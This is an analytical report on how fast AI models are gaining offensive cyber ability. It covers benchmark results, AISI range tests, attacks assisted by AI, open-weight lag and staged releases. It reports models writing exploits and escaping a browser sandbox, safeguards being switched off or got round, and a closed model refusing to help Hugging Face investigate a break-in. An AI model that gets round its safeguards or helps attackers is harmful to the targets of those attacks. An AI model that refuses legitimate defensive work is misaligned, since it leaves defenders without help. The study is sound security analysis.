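The incident is weaker evidence about what criminals can do. OpenAI was running its own models with its own computing power, while a criminal would need access to a comparable model and a way around its safeguards. The agents also had no use for what a criminal wants from a break-in, such as a ransom or records to sell, so the incident doesn't show how well they would have carried out the later steps needed to get it.

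In September, the news site The Record reported a similar case, in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test.

### Why AI use is hard to see

Investigators usually see the results of an attack and have to guess how the attacker prepared it. An exploit works without comments or help menus, so a careful attacker can delete everything that suggested AI had written the program in Google's May report. Investigators can also mistake a person's code for AI's, because many programmers now use AI to tidy code they wrote themselves.

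Records of conversations with a model are better evidence, but each company has only its own. Google could watch APT45 because the group used Gemini, but it can't watch attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. "exploit_agent" used models on the attackers' own machines as well as leading commercial ones. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers and Gemini users.

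Google didn't name a group or government behind "exploit_agent". It calls the people responsible Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, but such comments are easy to fake.

The dates are also uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that victims and software makers often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter. An error of a few weeks is large compared with an average of −7 days.

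Better detection can make attacks appear to increase. According to TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says*, Mandiant thought this had contributed to the high number of zero-days in 2023. Suppose attackers use 20 zero-days every month. If defenders detect 40% of them, the count is 8, as in Google's figures for 2025. If better tools raise that share to 55%, the count rises to 11, as in 2026, even though the attacks haven't changed. August is harder to explain this way, because Google counted 22 zero-days, and even perfect detection would have found only 20.

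## How fast the ability is growing and who has it first

The known attacks show what attackers could do with the models they had at the time. Models have improved a lot even since early 2026, and developers of the strongest ones have often let defenders use them first. How much this early access helps defenders depends on how fast models improve and how soon attackers get equally good ones.

### From two exploits to 181

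One of Anthropic's tests uses flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. According to *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the test, the model receives 50 categories of crash and a copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. It must then turn the crashes into working exploits.

Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, produced one 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. The 181 exploits can't all use different flaws, since the test has only 50 categories of crash. The test also ran the browser's engine by itself, so a real attacker would still have had to get past the browser's sandbox. In a separate case, however, the model escaped a web browser's sandbox by combining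 four flaws.

Other tests of the same two models show smaller gains. The CyberGym scores come from *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on the Hugging Face forum.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| OSS-Fuzz projects: crashes at the two lowest levels | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| OSS-Fuzz projects: complete control of a program | 0 | 10 |
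| CyberGym | 66.6% | 83.1% |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes in the OSS-Fuzz projects as Opus 4.6, but it improved more in its ability to exploit a flaw. Opus 4.6 never took complete control of a program, and its most serious result was a single crash at the third of the five severity levels.

Agents tested on CyberGym have to reproduce known flaws, so a model may remember some of the answers. Carlini and colleagues switched to searching for unknown flaws partly for this reason. CyberGym also can't show another doubling in success rate now that a score has reached 83%. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude's success rate on the test had doubled in four months by early February.

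In March 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". That gap favoured defenders, but within a month it no longer held for Anthropic's best model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute this skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at patching. Any developer that improves its models' programming ability may therefore also make them better at cyber attacks, even unintentionally.

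Using the model doesn't take much expertise either. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for flaws that would let an outsider run commands on a machine, and had a working exploit by the next morning.

### The newest models

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest practice network, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that the institute had expected the network to stay difficult for much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

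GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to break into the network. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run cost about $50, but the median is a better guide to what an attacker would pay. Both models built and repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen before on its ranges. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability under the company's own safety rules.

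Once a model breaks into a test network every time, that network can't show how much better the next model is. AISI also hasn't yet tested other companies' newest models on it, so there is no direct comparison with Claude Mythos 5.2 or Gemini 4. Google reported 88.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon on SEC-bench Pro, but that is a different kind of test, and we can't convert its score into a result on this network.

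### Measuring ability in human working time

Percentage scores stop at 100%, so some researchers measure how long a task a model can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. If a model completes 80% of the tasks that take an expert 20 minutes and 50% of those that take two hours, its 80% horizon is 20 minutes and its 50% horizon is two hours.

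AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, which is the model's time horizon. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Results from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons for software work in general, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

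Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts to measure models' 50% horizons, meaning how long a task takes a human expert when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. The horizon was about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

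A model's horizon also depends on how much its user spends. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3-Codex retry the tasks it had failed, with 10 million tokens instead of two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. At the trend's rate, that gain would take ten months. Some of it may come from having a second try. Still, a well-funded attacker or defender with last year's model may do as well as a poorer one with this year's.

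### A projection that has already failed

If a horizon starts at 16 minutes and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

16 minutes × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The table starts from Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025, and applies both of AISI's doubling times.

| End of | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---:|---:|
| September 2025 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
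| March 2026 | 27 minutes | 39 minutes |
| September 2026 | 45 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| September 2027 | 2.1 hours | 9.2 hours |

A modest change in the doubling time makes a fourfold difference after two years. But even the faster projection was too slow. It put the horizon at about 39 minutes in early April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out. On every attempt, the model completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. If that means a horizon of eight hours or more, the model was about 17 months ahead of the projection.

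Part of the error comes from starting with Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't the best model for security work when it came out. But AISI fitted its own curve to the best models, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that curve too. AISI doesn't know whether these results are a single jump or the start of a faster trend, and it warns against treating the curve as a prediction.

Projections could be wrong in either direction. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 12 hours, so it can't tell how quickly the best models' success falls off on longer ones. It timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The token limit makes the models look weaker than they are. On the other hand, the tasks are self-contained exercises with nobody defending the system, so an eight-hour time horizon doesn't show that a model could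 work inside a bank's network for eight hours without being noticed.

### How official forecasts have done

Government agencies have mostly made forecasts in words rather than numbers. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. Its main judgement was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks. This forecast was safe because a rise in attacks for any reason would have made it look right. Attacks may well have increased, but nobody has measured how many of them AI caused.

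NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, made bolder predictions. It correctly predicted that the most significant change would come from AI that helps people find flaws and write exploits. It also predicted that attackers would exploit published flaws sooner. The growth in attacks within a month of disclosure fits that prediction, but it could have other causes.

The agency was less successful with its claim that fully automated, advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Google's "exploit_agent" case may be such an attack, although whether it was "advanced" is debatable because it used flaws that already had patches. Even if it was, one attack wouldn't prove the estimate wrong, because "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35% on the scale that British intelligence analysts use.

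Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that AI has clearly begun to carry out attacks autonomously. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, it cites an espionage campaign using Claude that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025. AI carried out 80% to 90% of that operation, but people still made some of the decisions, as NCSC had predicted. Booz Allen is a defence contractor, and its report calls for more American investment in AI for both attack and defence.

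NCSC has changed its tone. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the day of the Zero Energy results, the agency says progress in AI changes every organisation's risk calculation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours; many organisations now take months to patch.

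An older academic forecast has held up better, perhaps because it avoided dates. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), by Lohn and Jackson of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used simple mathematical models of attack and defence. It concluded that automated exploit writing would help attackers more than automated patch writing would help defenders, but that installing patches faster could matter more than either. The backlog of unfixed flaws in 2026 fits this well. But hospitals, for example, can't use a forecast without dates to judge how soon they need to change.

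The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) expect AI to transform both attack and defence, and write in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that "the timeline is not years, it is months." This gives a rough date, but the claim is too broad to check.

### Giving defenders the model first

When models improve this quickly, even a few months' head start could be valuable. Carlini and colleagues think whether attackers benefit first depends partly on how carefully AI companies release such models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the ability to write exploits was one of the main reasons for offering Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to everyone. They were less worried about the model's ability to find complex flaws than about its ability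 to combine several into a complete attack.

Other companies have also restricted early access to their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Cyber in a limited preview for security professionals only, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, and Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon to vetted defenders first.

A company can also release a model to everyone but add safeguards that limit what it will do. This lets far more people use the model for ordinary work than a list of approved customers would, but it is a weaker barrier because anyone can keep trying to get round the safeguards. The espionage campaign of 2025 used a model that its developer controlled and could monitor. AISI switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards when it tested the model, so its results show what someone could do after getting past them or with a version that lacks them.

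### How far behind are the open models?

Restrictions work only until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, most likely an open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models. Through most of 2025, they had been six to ten months behind.

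AISI's estimate is a range because its tests gave different results. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack with many steps, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the second result because AISI has few practice networks. Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5, which is within AISI's range.

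At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means open models can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best closed models. They are also much cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. The lower price matters most to criminals who attack many small targets.

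Lags measured this way can change suddenly. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and tests whether it can build a complete exploit (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

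K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out three months later and was much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Anthropic's model, which represented the best closed ones of June 2026. The two did about equally well on three new practice networks with stronger security than AISI's early ones, but neither completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so it was four or five months behind Anthropic's model.

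*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these networks as a small company's, with antivirus software running on every machine. A successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. AISI had to use a version of Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, but it tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it, and the model refused nothing.

### Seven months for Glasswing

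Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, Glasswing gave defenders about seven months before criminals could download a comparable model.

That was long enough for Mozilla to find and fix hundreds of flaws. It was too short for the open-source projects that Anthropic searched, whose maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws by then. It was also too short for users who install fixes slowly. A hospital that takes 471 days to install a fix would still be vulnerable more than eight months after the open model came out, even if the fix had been ready on the first day.

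The seven months could also be a misleading guide to the next head start. Attackers don't need a model as good as Mythos Preview to attack small, poorly protected targets, so for those targets the head start was shorter or never existed.

### Moonshot removes its hacking data

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that its release wouldn't extend what freely available models could do.

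Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on. It traced this to security content in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to write an exploit that could run any command.

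| Model | Flaws exploited in Moonshot's test |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking data | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. This agrees with Carlini and colleagues' finding at Anthropic that the skill grew out of general programming ability. A developer probably can't remove most of the skill without also making the model worse at programming, which few would accept.

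The removal also does little to stop an attacker who downloads DeepSeek's model, which scored higher, or retrains Kimi with the missing kind of data. But Moonshot's reasons for releasing the model don't depend on it being harmless. The company says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps people check old code that rarely gets a security review. It wants such abilities to spread gradually.

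When Maier wrote, nobody outside Moonshot could check these figures. AISI's later comparison with a model from June gives some support to the claim about relative position, but it doesn't show whether three months, or five, is gradual enough.

### What governments see first

Governments get some models before the public does. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it about a week later. The test results and NCSC's warning came out on 1 December. Officials therefore had several days' notice before the launch, but a hospital relying on their warning heard about two weeks after it. Until then, the hospital's main protection was the safeguards on the public version.

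In early December 2026, a dispute about cryptography raised the question of how much control governments should have over such research. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses that their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

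Secrecy may be more useful for a weakness in an encryption method than for an ordinary flaw. If thousands of programs share the method, no single patch can remove the weakness, and every program may have to change, which takes far longer than seven months. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so unlike ordinary users, it has a reason to keep a weakness secret, just as it does with the flaws in its stockpile.

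The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research down, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Open models are only slightly behind the leading closed ones, which is a good reason to take her objection seriously. If another group can find the same weakness within months, a pause mostly takes away time that defenders need to replace the weak method.

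### Leaks and people left out

The head start can end early if somebody steals the model or misuses an approved customer's account. Each extra partner makes both more likely, but a shorter list leaves more defenders without the model. Anthropic started with about 50 partners, enough to cover many of the most widely used programs but only a tiny share of the organisations that attackers might target.

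Firefox users benefit from Mozilla's access wherever they live. But a regional bank that wrote its own payment software has to search the code for flaws itself, as does a government with a tax system that nobody else uses. The NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, and predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace and a large number that don't.

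Access also differs between countries. American companies decide who may use the strongest restricted models, and US and British officials learn early what those models can do. A security team in a country that neither government trusts may have to wait for an open model, which attackers will get on the same day.

Vetting can also leave defenders without help when they need it quickly, as happened to Hugging Face when a closed model refused to help investigate a break-in at the company. A company could avoid this by applying for vetted access in advance, but the organisations least prepared for an attack are also the least likely to have applied.
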